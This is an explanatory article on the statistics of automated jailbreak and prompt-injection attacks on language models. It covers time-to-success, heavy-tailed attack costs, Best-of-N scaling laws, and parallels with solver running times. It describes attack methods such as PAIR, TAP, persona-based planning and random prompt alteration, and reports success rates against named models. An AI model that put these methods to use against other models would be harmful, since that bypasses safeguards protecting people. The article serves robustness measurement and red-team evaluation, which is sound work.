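# Heavy-tailed attack costs and what they mean for claims that an AI model is robust

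## Attacks as random search, and what a robustness claim asserts

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. Much of the search for jailbreaks is now automated, with a program sending the model one prompt after another until a response counts as a success. Developers and outside testers run the same kind of program to measure a model's robustness (how well its refusals hold up under attack), and they usually report the attack success rate.

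A success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had, and the number of tries needed for the first success varies a great deal. If the variation is mild, the average is a fair summary of the effort an attack takes, and a modest test gives a rough idea of what a larger attack would achieve. But a few very long searches dominate the average when the variation is extreme, and a modest test can then mislead badly. Statisticians call a quantity that varies this much heavy-tailed. Computer scientists have known about the problem since the 1990s from solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to combinatorial puzzles. Their running times can differ enormously.

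### The attack loop

An automated attack consists of three steps in sequence (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*). Given a request (one harmful task that the attacker wants done), the attacker draws a prompt. The target, which is the model under attack, draws a response to that prompt. A judge, which may be a person or a program, marks the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. One pass through these steps is an attempt. The attacker repeats the steps until the judge returns a 1 or the budget runs out. The budget is the most attempts, computation, money or time that the attacker may use.

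Every step involves chance. The attacker is often a language model, and language models normally pick each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same instructions produce a different prompt each time. The target picks its words the same way. If the judge is also a language model, it may judge the same response differently on a second run.

An attack can succeed through the target's randomness alone. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Llama 2-7B answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at a common sampling setting, without changing the wording. In their main benchmark, a single answer to each request had produced no successes. With 100 answers per request, all 50 requests produced at least one success according to one judge, and 25 did according to another.

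The number of attempts an attack needs to succeed depends on which judge decides what counts as success, so the gap between those two judges matters. The lenient judge counted any response that lacked a stock refusal phrase, so incoherent or unrelated text could pass. The stricter one, a Qwen3 model, graded how specific and convincing the answer was. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found gaps of this kind on much newer models. Franco attacked three Anthropic models, using a fast scorer to steer the search and a panel of five other models to check the results afterwards, with four votes needed to confirm a success. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes the scorer had flagged, depending on the attack and the target.

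In the simplest attacks, each attempt is independent of the others. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, resends a prompt with random surface changes. Feng and colleagues assume this independence throughout. Other attacks build on earlier attempts. In PAIR, one of the methods in Franco's study, an attacker model reads the target's last refusal and rewrites the prompt to get past it, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. TAP, also in Franco's study, grows a tree of candidate prompts, scores the responses, extends the promising branches and drops the rest. The attack in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plans ahead. It invents a persona, splits the harmful task into phases and works through them over up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan fails, it makes another, up to ten plans in all.

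A run is one execution of an attack from a fresh random start. When an attack uses feedback, the attempts within a run depend on each other, and unlucky early attempts can hurt all the later ones. Simply repeating a prompt can also produce dependent attempts. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that when a user regenerates an answer in ChatGPT, the new answer may depend on the earlier ones.

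Feedback seems to pay. With TAP, Franco confirmed successes on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 tries. (The comparison flatters TAP somewhat, because each TAP try is a whole tree of prompts.)

### Time-to-success

Write $T$ for the time-to-success, the number of attempts up to and including the first success on a request. Two functions describe it. The survival function, $S(t) = P(T > t)$, is the probability that no success has occurred by attempt $t$. The name comes from medical statistics, where it gives the share of patients still alive. The hazard, $h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \geq t)$, is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Getting through $t$ attempts means getting through each of them in turn, so

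$$S(t) = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t)).$$

Talokar and colleagues apply these functions to their planning attack and measure time in whole plans. The mathematics works for any unit, but a tester has to state the unit because the amount of work in one unit differs between attacks. One of those plans can take ten turns, while GCG, an attack in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, runs 250 optimisation steps to produce a single scored response.

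In a robustness test, many searches end without a success because the tester stops them at some limit. Statisticians call such a search censored. The tester learns only that $T$ is larger than the limit. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a prompt that draws an unsafe response about once in a million samples. A tester who takes ten samples will almost certainly see no unsafe response and may wrongly conclude that there is no risk. Dropping the censored searches from the data makes attacks look quicker than they are, because only the quick searches remain.

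The usual published figure is a statement about survival functions. ASR@N, the attack success rate at $N$, is the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. Request $i$ counts as a success if its $T$ is at most $N$, which has probability $1 - S_i(N)$. Over $n$ requests the expected rate is therefore

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(N),$$

or one minus the survival function averaged over requests. A single ASR is one point on a curve. The order of two attacks can depend on which point a tester picks: in an experiment by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration of prompts did worse than a method called ADV-LLM at one attempt and had overtaken it by 15.

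Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate, despite its name, normally counts requests and not attacks. In one published comparison they examined, one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request in which to find a success and the rival had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The definition also varies. Franco divides successes by attempts, so a request tried in six disguises counts six times in the denominator.

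### Constant and sinking chances of success

Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability, 1%, whatever happened before. The hazard is then constant at 1%, and $S(t) = 0.99^t$. The mean time-to-success is $1/0.01 = 100$ attempts. The median is 69, because $0.99^{69}$ is just under one half, and 99% of searches end within 459 attempts. The chance of success within 90 attempts is about 60%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, even though the attack never improves. An attacker who has already failed 300 times still needs 100 more attempts on average. Only about one search in 23,000 takes more than 1,000 attempts.

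In this case the survival function decays exponentially. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every rate $\lambda > 0$, the product $e^{\lambda t} S(t)$ grows without limit as $t$ increases. This requires the hazard to keep falling towards zero as failures accumulate. If the hazard drops from 5% to 0.1% and then stays there, searches can be long, but the tail is still exponential. A power-law tail is a heavy tail in which $S(t)$ is roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$ for large $t$, so each doubling of the number of attempts divides the share of unfinished searches by about $2^{\alpha}$.

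For comparison with the constant case, take $S(t) = 69/(69+t)$, a power law with $\alpha = 1$. Its median is also 69, and the first attempt is slightly more likely to succeed, at 1 in 70. But the hazard at attempt $t$ is $1/(69+t)$, which has halved by attempt 71 and is below 0.1% by attempt 1,000.

| Attempts made | Searches unfinished, constant 1% chance | Searches unfinished, power law |
|---|---|---|
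| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 459 | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.7% |

A tester who saw only the first 69 attempts would have trouble telling these two searches apart, but their means are very different. The mean of $T$ equals the sum $S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + \cdots$, which is 100 in the constant case. For the power law, the sum is $69 \times (1/69 + 1/70 + 1/71 + \cdots)$, which grows without bound. The mean is therefore infinite, even though half of all searches finish within 69 attempts and every search finishes eventually. Any power-law tail with $\alpha$ of 1 or less also has an infinite mean.

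When the true average is infinite, the average a tester measures rises with the limit on attempts per search. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the average spent is about 190. With a limit of 10,000 it is about 344, and with a limit of a million it is about 662. Each increase comes entirely from the few searches that were still unfinished at the lower limit. Talokar and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that adds up the chance of having succeeded by each plan from the first to the tenth. This sum is always finite, but it ignores whatever happens after the tenth plan.

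Evidence that a distribution has a heavy tail doesn't by itself show that its mean is infinite. A power law with $\alpha = 1.5$ has a finite mean but infinite variance, and some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have all moments finite.

### Variation between requests and variation between runs

Franco reports that successful attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two refinement steps, so the hazard was highest at the start. One possible reason is that some requests are easier than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, leaving the hard ones, so the hazard over the whole pool drops even though no single request has become harder. Runs on the same request may also differ, with some succeeding quickly and others getting stuck on an approach that doesn't work.

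Attack cost can vary between requests, between runs on the same request, or both, and an attacker would respond differently to each kind of variation. Restarting gains nothing if the request is hard and every attempt has the same small chance of success, but it may help a lot if the run has gone wrong. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to attack the same request many times from fresh starts.

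Published robustness figures often mix the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which has since been succeeded by Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email. In one test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of a given scenario resisting all 200 would have been about four in a billion, yet nine scenarios did. The chances were plainly very unequal, but these totals fit nine harder scenarios as well as nine searches that went badly.

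The same document shows that such a figure depends closely on the attacker and the exact target. A version of the attacker with longer and more varied training, given the same 200 attempts on the same scenarios, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. The target was a system of several models, and every success in both tests came from its weaker part, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8, to which a safety filter had diverted most of the requests.

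On a separate benchmark of attacks from public competitions, Anthropic reports success rates for Fable 5.1 of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15. These rates are based on five successes in 7,124 trials, too few to show the shape of a curve. The earlier Fable 5 had higher rates of 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% at the same numbers of attempts, which makes its curve easier to assess. A constant 0.6% chance per attempt would have produced a rate of about 8.6% at 15 attempts, so Fable 5's rate rose more slowly than a constant chance would predict.

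A claim such as "5% success at 100 attempts" means that, for a certain set of requests, attacker, target and judge, 5 requests in 100 yielded at least one success within 100 attempts each. For the other 95, the tester knows only that $T$ is above 100. Very different models could produce this figure. If every attempt on every request has the same chance of success, about 0.05%, the success rate rises to 40% at 1,000 attempts and passes 99% at 10,000. If instead attacks succeed quickly on 5% of the requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 5% however many more attempts are made.

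Or suppose that the requests are all alike, but only one run in 20 succeeds, early on, and the other 19 never would, however long they continued. Longer runs don't help the attacker, but ten fresh runs of 100 attempts on each request would break 40% of them. With one run per request, a tester can't distinguish this model from the one with a few weak requests. The tester could identify the model with a constant chance of success per attempt only by recording when each success came, because that model's successes would be spread about evenly over the 100 attempts.

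## How unequal difficulty among requests makes attack cost heavy-tailed

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a third of the requests in a pool, 1% on another third and 0.1% on the rest. The first attempt on a request then has a 3.7% chance of success on average. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the easiest third, and the next attempt on a remaining request has a 0.36% chance of success. After 1,000 attempts, almost all the remaining requests are from the hardest third, and that chance has settled at 0.1%.

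Because the hazard settles there, this pool eventually has an exponential tail, though a slow one. The hazard would keep falling if the pool also held some requests at 0.01%, some at 0.001%, and so on without end. Unequal difficulty can therefore produce a heavy tail even if no run goes wrong, but only if very hard requests are common enough. Mathematicians can say exactly how common they must be, and for AI models the answer came from work on an attack from December 2024.

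### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack mentioned earlier that resends a request with random surface changes, such as altered capitalization. The attack needs no access to the target's internals. It doesn't adapt after failed attempts, so every attempt on a given request has the same chance of success. This makes it well suited to studying how requests differ.

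The test covered eight language models and 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People reviewed every response that the automated judge had flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, with the request unaltered, had worked for 0.6%. After 100 attempts, the success rates were already 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an attack of that size on GPT-4o cost $9.

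The remaining successes took far more attempts, and the attack had still failed on 22% of requests after 10,000. If all requests had been equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to refuse, the 41% success rate at 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and the attack would have succeeded on more than 99% of requests by attempt 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx A N^{-\alpha},$$

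which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Once the success rate is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is nearly the same as $1-\text{ASR@}N$, the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula describes a power-law tail. At lower rates the two quantities differ. With half the requests broken, they are 0.69 and 0.50.

The fit was good enough for forecasting. From the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, it predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average, though its predictions tended to be too low where the final rate was high. On GPT-4o the points curved slightly below the line because the number of unbroken requests fell a little faster than a power law predicts. Repeatedly sending the unaltered request gave a shallower line, so the random alterations must have changed the chances of success as well as supplying extra attempts.

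GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old, and much of the evidence on 2026 models concerns single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt extracts help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model in 2.8% of them, with rates from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. An average success rate per attempt doesn't show how the chance of success would grow if someone kept trying the same request.

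The research organisation FAR.AI looked instead for single jailbreaks that work on many requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Random search found many of these for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and expert guidance found roughly ten times as many. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), no universal jailbreak for those two models cost less than an estimated $14,000, and the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Random search can evidently still succeed against some recent models, but these figures don't show the shape of the cost distribution's tail.

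A few results cover several attempt budgets. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. If each attempt had a constant 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% at ten and 99% at 100. The attacker adapted as it went, so this isn't pure repeated sampling, but the actual rate at 100 attempts is far below 99%. Curves that reach into the thousands of attempts come from older or smaller models. Feng and colleagues, whose longest curves run to 1,000 attempts, left out the most expensive frontier models to save money.

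### Exponential on each request, power law on average

If each attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $\theta_i$, then $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-\theta_i)^N$, which falls exponentially as $N$ grows. But in the fitted curve, the average of this probability over requests appeared to fall as a power law. The same thing happened when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) set out this puzzle and solved it.

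Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request separately, using the Best-of-N data and results for a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. Each curve fell exponentially, as expected, and the power law appeared only in the average. The power law therefore had to come from the distribution of the $\theta_i$.

Let $p(\theta)$ be the density of success probabilities over the population of requests. The average survival function is

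$$\bar S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^N\, p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

For large $N$, the factor $(1-\theta)^N$ is close to $e^{-N\theta}$, which is nearly zero for any request whose $\theta$ is much larger than $1/N$. After 1,000 attempts, only requests with a success chance of around one in a thousand or less per attempt still contribute much to the average failure rate. For large $N$, that rate therefore depends almost entirely on the density of $\theta$ near zero.

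Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems about this. By the sufficiency theorem, if the density behaves like $C\theta^{\alpha-1}$ near zero, with $C$ and $\alpha$ positive and a remainder that vanishes faster, then for large $N$

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \sim C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Substituting the assumed density into the integral gives the formula, since $\int_0^\infty e^{-N\theta}\, C\theta^{\alpha-1}\, d\theta = C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}$.

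The necessity theorem is the converse. If $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ approaches $AN^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$, then, under mild regularity conditions, the density must approach $\frac{A}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\theta^{\alpha-1}$ near zero.

The share of requests with a success probability below some small $x$ is proportional to $x^{\alpha}$, so the exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly that share shrinks as $x$ falls. Lowering $x$ by a factor of 100 cuts the share to a hundredth of its size if $\alpha = 1$, but only to a tenth if $\alpha = 0.5$. A small exponent therefore means that many requests are nearly unbreakable and that the success rate climbs slowly.

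The necessity theorem concerns the limit of large $N$, so testers can't use it to infer the number of very hard requests from a line that looks straight over a finite range of attempts. A line that looks straight between 10 and 10,000 attempts gives information about success probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000, but not about smaller ones. With 159 requests, the position of the end of the line also depends on a handful of the hardest requests.

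Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was the one exception to the pattern in the Best-of-N data. Its $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ fell faster than any power law. This follows from the theorems, because the attack broke every request on this model within the budget and the estimated success probabilities included no cluster near zero. If the hardest request in a pool has success probability $\theta_{\min} > 0$, the average survival function is at most $(1-\theta_{\min})^N$, which decays exponentially in $N$. Llama 3 8B had no tail of hard requests because it couldn't refuse any request consistently.

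### The Beta case

One family of distributions makes the whole calculation explicit. The Beta distribution has density

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b) = \frac{\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The parameter $a$ controls the crowding near zero and $b$ the crowding near one, and the mean, which is also the expected ASR@1, is $a/(a+b)$. Feng and colleagues assume this distribution for the success probabilities of requests.

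Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^N$ merely turns $b$ into $b+N$ in the exponent, so the integral has an exact value:

$$\bar S(N) = \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)} .$$

For large $N$ the last fraction approaches $N^{-a}$, which gives

$$\bar S(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}.$$

The tail exponent is $a$. The pool's hazard is $h(t) = 1 - \bar S(t)/\bar S(t-1) = a/(a+b+t-1)$, which falls towards zero roughly as $a/t$ even though each request's hazard is constant. The power law $69/(69+t)$ from the earlier comparison is the Beta case with $a=1$ and $b=69$, so a pool of requests with constant individual hazards can produce that curve exactly.

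The mean follows in the same way. A request with success probability $\theta$ takes $1/\theta$ attempts on average, so the mean time-to-success over the population is the average of $1/\theta$. Dividing the density by $\theta$ turns $a$ into $a-1$, and

$$E[T] = \frac{B(a-1,\,b)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{a+b-1}{a-1} \quad \text{if } a>1.$$

If $a$ is 1 or less, the integral diverges at zero and the mean is infinite. Even a finite mean can be large. With $a = 1.1$ and $b = 11$, one attempt succeeds with probability 1/11, or about 9%, averaged over requests. The formula gives a mean of 111 attempts, compared with 11 if all requests had that same chance.

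Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to data from all 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges, and in ten of them the fitted $a$ was below 1, ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12. The two values above 1, 1.01 and 1.44, both came from the attack ADV-LLM against Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt generator had been trained on a close relative of that model, which may be why few requests were hard for it. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the same attack had the smallest exponents, 0.15 and 0.16. The exponent therefore depends on the attack, target, judge and request set together, and a tester can't quote it as a property of the model.

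Feng and colleagues used $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$ for their simulations, which are near the fitted values for random text alteration against GPT-4.1-mini (0.37 and 2.14 under one judge). The simulation values give an ASR@1 of $0.4/4.4$, or 9.1%. Since $\Gamma(4.4)/\Gamma(4)$ is about 1.69, the unbroken share is about $1.69\,N^{-0.4}$ once $N$ is large. The expected success rate passes 50% after 17 or 18 attempts, reaches 95% at about 6,600, and reaches 99% at about 370,000.

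If every request had the same 9.1% chance of being broken per attempt, 49 attempts would be enough to break 99% of them. The two pools have the same ASR@1, and their medians are not far apart (8 attempts with equal difficulty and 18 with unequal difficulty), but the unequal pool needs more than 7,000 times as many attempts to reach 99%. Because its exponent is 0.4, each further tenfold cut in its unbroken share takes $10^{2.5}$, or about 316, times as many attempts.

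This example gives results close to those of the prompt-injection test of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier. The success rate per attempt is 9.1% in the example and 9.26% in the test, and the share broken within 200 attempts is 80% in the example and 78% in the test. The test used an adaptive attacker, and with only 40 scenarios the agreement could be luck. Still, it shows that a spread this wide is plausible.

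As in the earlier power-law example, the average number of attempts a tester measures rises with the limit per request. Here it rises faster, from about 172 with a limit of 1,000 attempts to about 702 with a limit of 10,000. At the higher limit, the 4% of requests still unbroken account for 60% of all attempts.

The mean number of attempts over any fixed list of breakable requests is finite, because it is the average of finitely many numbers $1/\theta_i$. An infinite mean is a property of the population from which the requests are drawn, and it implies that the average over a list keeps growing as the list gets longer. The hardest request can also account for most of that average. If 159 requests are drawn from the Beta(0.4, 4) population, there is an even chance that the hardest has a success probability below one in four million. That request alone would add more than 25,000 attempts to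 the list's average. A second list of 159 requests, drawn in the same way, could easily have an average ten times higher or lower.

Attack cost is heavy-tailed for an attacker who needs one particular answer or nearly all the answers, but not for one who will accept any answer. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt and needs only one success. Each attempt then has the average chance of success, 1 in 11, so the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is $(10/11)^N$. This probability falls exponentially with $N$, and 49 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success.

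### Where the power law stops

A power law requires success probabilities that come arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens if they don't. Let $\theta_{\min}$ be the lowest per-attempt success probability in the population, so that no request is safe with a probability above $\hat p = 1-\theta_{\min}$. Assume that the share of requests whose safe probability lies within a small relative distance $\varepsilon$ of $\hat p$ is about $c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$. Then, for large $N$,

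$$\bar S(N) \sim c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}, \qquad \mu = -\log(1-\theta_{\min}).$$

If $\theta_{\min}$ is zero, so is $\mu$, and the exponential factor disappears, leaving the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, the exponential factor starts to dominate at a budget of around $1/\theta_{\min}$. One of the simple distributions that Schaeffer and colleagues list is an example of this second case. A density proportional to $1/\theta$ that starts at a lower limit $l$ gives $(1-l)^N/N$, a power law multiplied by an exponential factor.

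A very low minimum success probability is enough to remove the heavy tail. Rescaling the success probabilities in the Beta(0.4, 4) pool to the range from 0.1% to 100% raises ASR@1 only from 9.1% to 9.2%. But the attacker now breaks 99% of requests within about 2,070 attempts instead of 370,000, and the mean number of attempts needed to break a request falls from infinity to about 150.

Conversely, Feng and colleagues point out that a filter or a hard refusal may make some requests strictly unbreakable for a given attack. If a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$ and the mean is infinite for any $a$. The table gives the share of requests still unbroken in each version of the example.

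| Attempts per request | Beta(0.4, 4) | With a floor of 0.1% | With 2% unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | practically none | 6.2% |

On a set of 159 requests, a measured share near 26% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. So a test that ends at 100 attempts can't distinguish these three situations, even though the attacker's long-run prospects in them are very different.

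Halder and colleagues saw both kinds of curve in experiments. Plain repeated sampling of the harmful requests gave a power law on instruction-tuned models from the open Llama and OLMo families. The exponential factor appeared when they added text that an optimisation attack (GCG or AutoDAN) had crafted to weaken refusals. Under attack, the curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the straight line, but the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

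One proposed explanation for this uses the spin glass, a physicist's model of disordered magnets in which the likely states form many separate clusters. Producing a response corresponds to landing in one of the clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Injected text makes the unsafe clusters more likely. If this effect is weak, some requests remain almost perfectly safe and the power law survives. If it is strong, even the safest request has a definite chance of an unsafe response. The spin-glass model has only two possible tokens, while a language model has many thousands, so it shows that such a mechanism could work but not that language models contain it.

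Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this account of its end. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests from the AdvBench test set. The attack mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test with altered characters gave the same structure. For the longest curves, Biroli made 10,000 attempts per request on two of the models, both Qwen.

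Biroli found that the tail's local exponent, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no plateau. If the tail were a power law, the exponent would level off. The proposed explanation gives each request a barrier of height $E$ and a success probability of $e^{-E}$. The barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve, so the success probabilities are lognormal. As the success probability $\theta$ approaches zero, a lognormal density falls faster than any power of $\theta$, which rules out a true power law by the necessity theorem.

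The lognormal version also forecast better. Biroli fitted it and the Beta distribution to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated both to 10,000. The lognormal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, while the Beta forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one.

The difference between the two distributions matters a great deal for attack cost because a lognormal spread still produces a heavy tail, since success probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, but keeps the mean finite. Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that a typical request takes about 80 attempts and that the mean over all requests is about 380. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose requests vary much less in difficulty, the same calculation gives about 21 and 25. The attack was the same on both models, so the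 effect of unequal difficulty can depend heavily on the model.

Biroli attributes the exponential ending to the length of the request list. On a list of $P$ requests, the average survival function is a sum of $P$ exponentials. At large budgets only the hardest request is left, so the curve follows that request's exponential. In random subsets of the data, the change to an exponential came later in those with more requests. It also depended on the judge, coming at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge on the smaller Qwen model and beyond 10,000 with a stricter judge.

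The theorem of Halder and colleagues is compatible with this, since the hardest request on a fixed list sets the floor. The disagreement is over whether a floor would remain if testers kept adding requests. Comparing curves with and without injected text doesn't resolve it, because an injection that makes every request easier also makes the hardest one easier, so the break comes earlier on any finite list. Biroli's framework doesn't cover attacks such as GCG that improve a prompt step by step. Testers could resolve the disagreement by repeating the injected attack on increasingly large request sets and recording whether the break moves to larger budgets. If the break stays at the same budget, the floor is real and the attacker's mean cost is finite. If it keeps moving, the tail remains heavy, and whether the mean is finite depends on how quickly requests become rarer as difficulty increases.

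## Heavy-tailed running times on a single problem in solver research

We can't tell from a heavy tail across a pool of requests whether repeated runs on one request also vary widely. Computer scientists met the same ambiguity in the 1990s, when they noticed that a few problems took a solver far longer than others generated in the same way. These problems were often not hard in themselves, since renaming their variables made them easy. The solver was slow because it happened to make its choices in an order that suited the problem badly.

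As with attacks, separating the two explanations takes many runs on the same problem. Hoos and Stützle (1998) pointed out in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* that most earlier studies had instead measured cost across a sample of randomly generated problems.

### Backtrack search with random choices

A typical task for these solvers is to complete a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Some cells are already filled, and a backtracking solver fills the rest one at a time. When it reaches a cell with no legal symbol left, it undoes its latest choice and tries another symbol in that earlier cell. If it runs out of symbols there too, it goes back one choice further. Each undone choice is called a backtrack, and researchers usually measure running time in backtracks because the count doesn't depend on the computer.

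The possible sequences of choices form a tree, which branches wherever a cell could take several symbols. The solver records the branches it has tried, so it eventually finds a solution or proves that none exists.

A rule of thumb decides which cell to fill next, for example the one with the fewest legal symbols. Several cells often tie, and an ordinary solver breaks the tie in a fixed order, so every run on a problem is identical. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, broke ties at random instead. Ties were rare in solvers with very precise rules, so for those solvers the researchers treated all options scoring within a set percentage of the best as tied. Each run can then take a different path through the same tree, and any variation in running time comes only from the solver's random choices.

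### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Gomes and colleagues ran a solver of this kind 10,000 times on a single Latin square with 11 rows and 30% of its cells already filled. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but about 50 runs (0.5%) were still unfinished after 100,000. If the hazard had been constant, fewer than one run in a million would have needed more than 20 backtracks.

On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were still unfinished after 1,000,000. With a constant hazard, only 4% would have been unfinished after 2,000. Both problems had solutions, and every run would eventually have found one.

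As the number of runs on the Latin square grew, the median running time quickly settled at 1 backtrack, but the mean kept jumping. A power-law tail with $\alpha$ below 1 produces this behavior. If the chance that a run takes more than $x$ backtracks is about $Cx^{-\alpha}$, the longest of $n$ runs typically takes about $(Cn)^{1/\alpha}$ backtracks. This grows faster than $n$, so the longest run takes about as much time as all the others combined, however many runs the researcher makes. The mean drifts down during a series of short runs and jumps at the next very long one. Gomes and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.47 for this Latin square, which implies that making ten times as many runs raises the typical mean about 14-fold.

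They found similar tails on most of the solvable problems that needed a lot of searching, including more than two dozen other Latin squares, a logistics plan and a code optimisation task. Some easy problems had no such tail, and neither did any unsolvable problem they tried. To prove that a problem has no solution, a solver must rule out the whole search tree, so luck affects its running time less.

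### How an early mistake traps the search

Suppose the solver puts a wrong symbol in a cell early on, and no contradiction appears until many cells later. The solver then revises its latest choices, which aren't the cause, and has to work through every combination of the later choices before it returns to the mistake. Those combinations all lie in a dead subtree, a part of the tree that contains no solution.

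A clear example comes from graph colouring, where the solver must give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. If the choices so far leave three mutually linked points with only red and green between them, the colouring can't succeed. As Jia and Moore (2004) explain in *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, the solver will run into this triangle again and again while it recolours other points. They proved that on sparse random networks, two simple backtracking solvers have a definite chance of finishing with no backtracks at all and also a definite chance of needing a number that grows exponentially with the size of the network. (These probabilities cover the choice of network as well as the solver's choices, so the proof doesn't concern repeated runs on one fixed network.)

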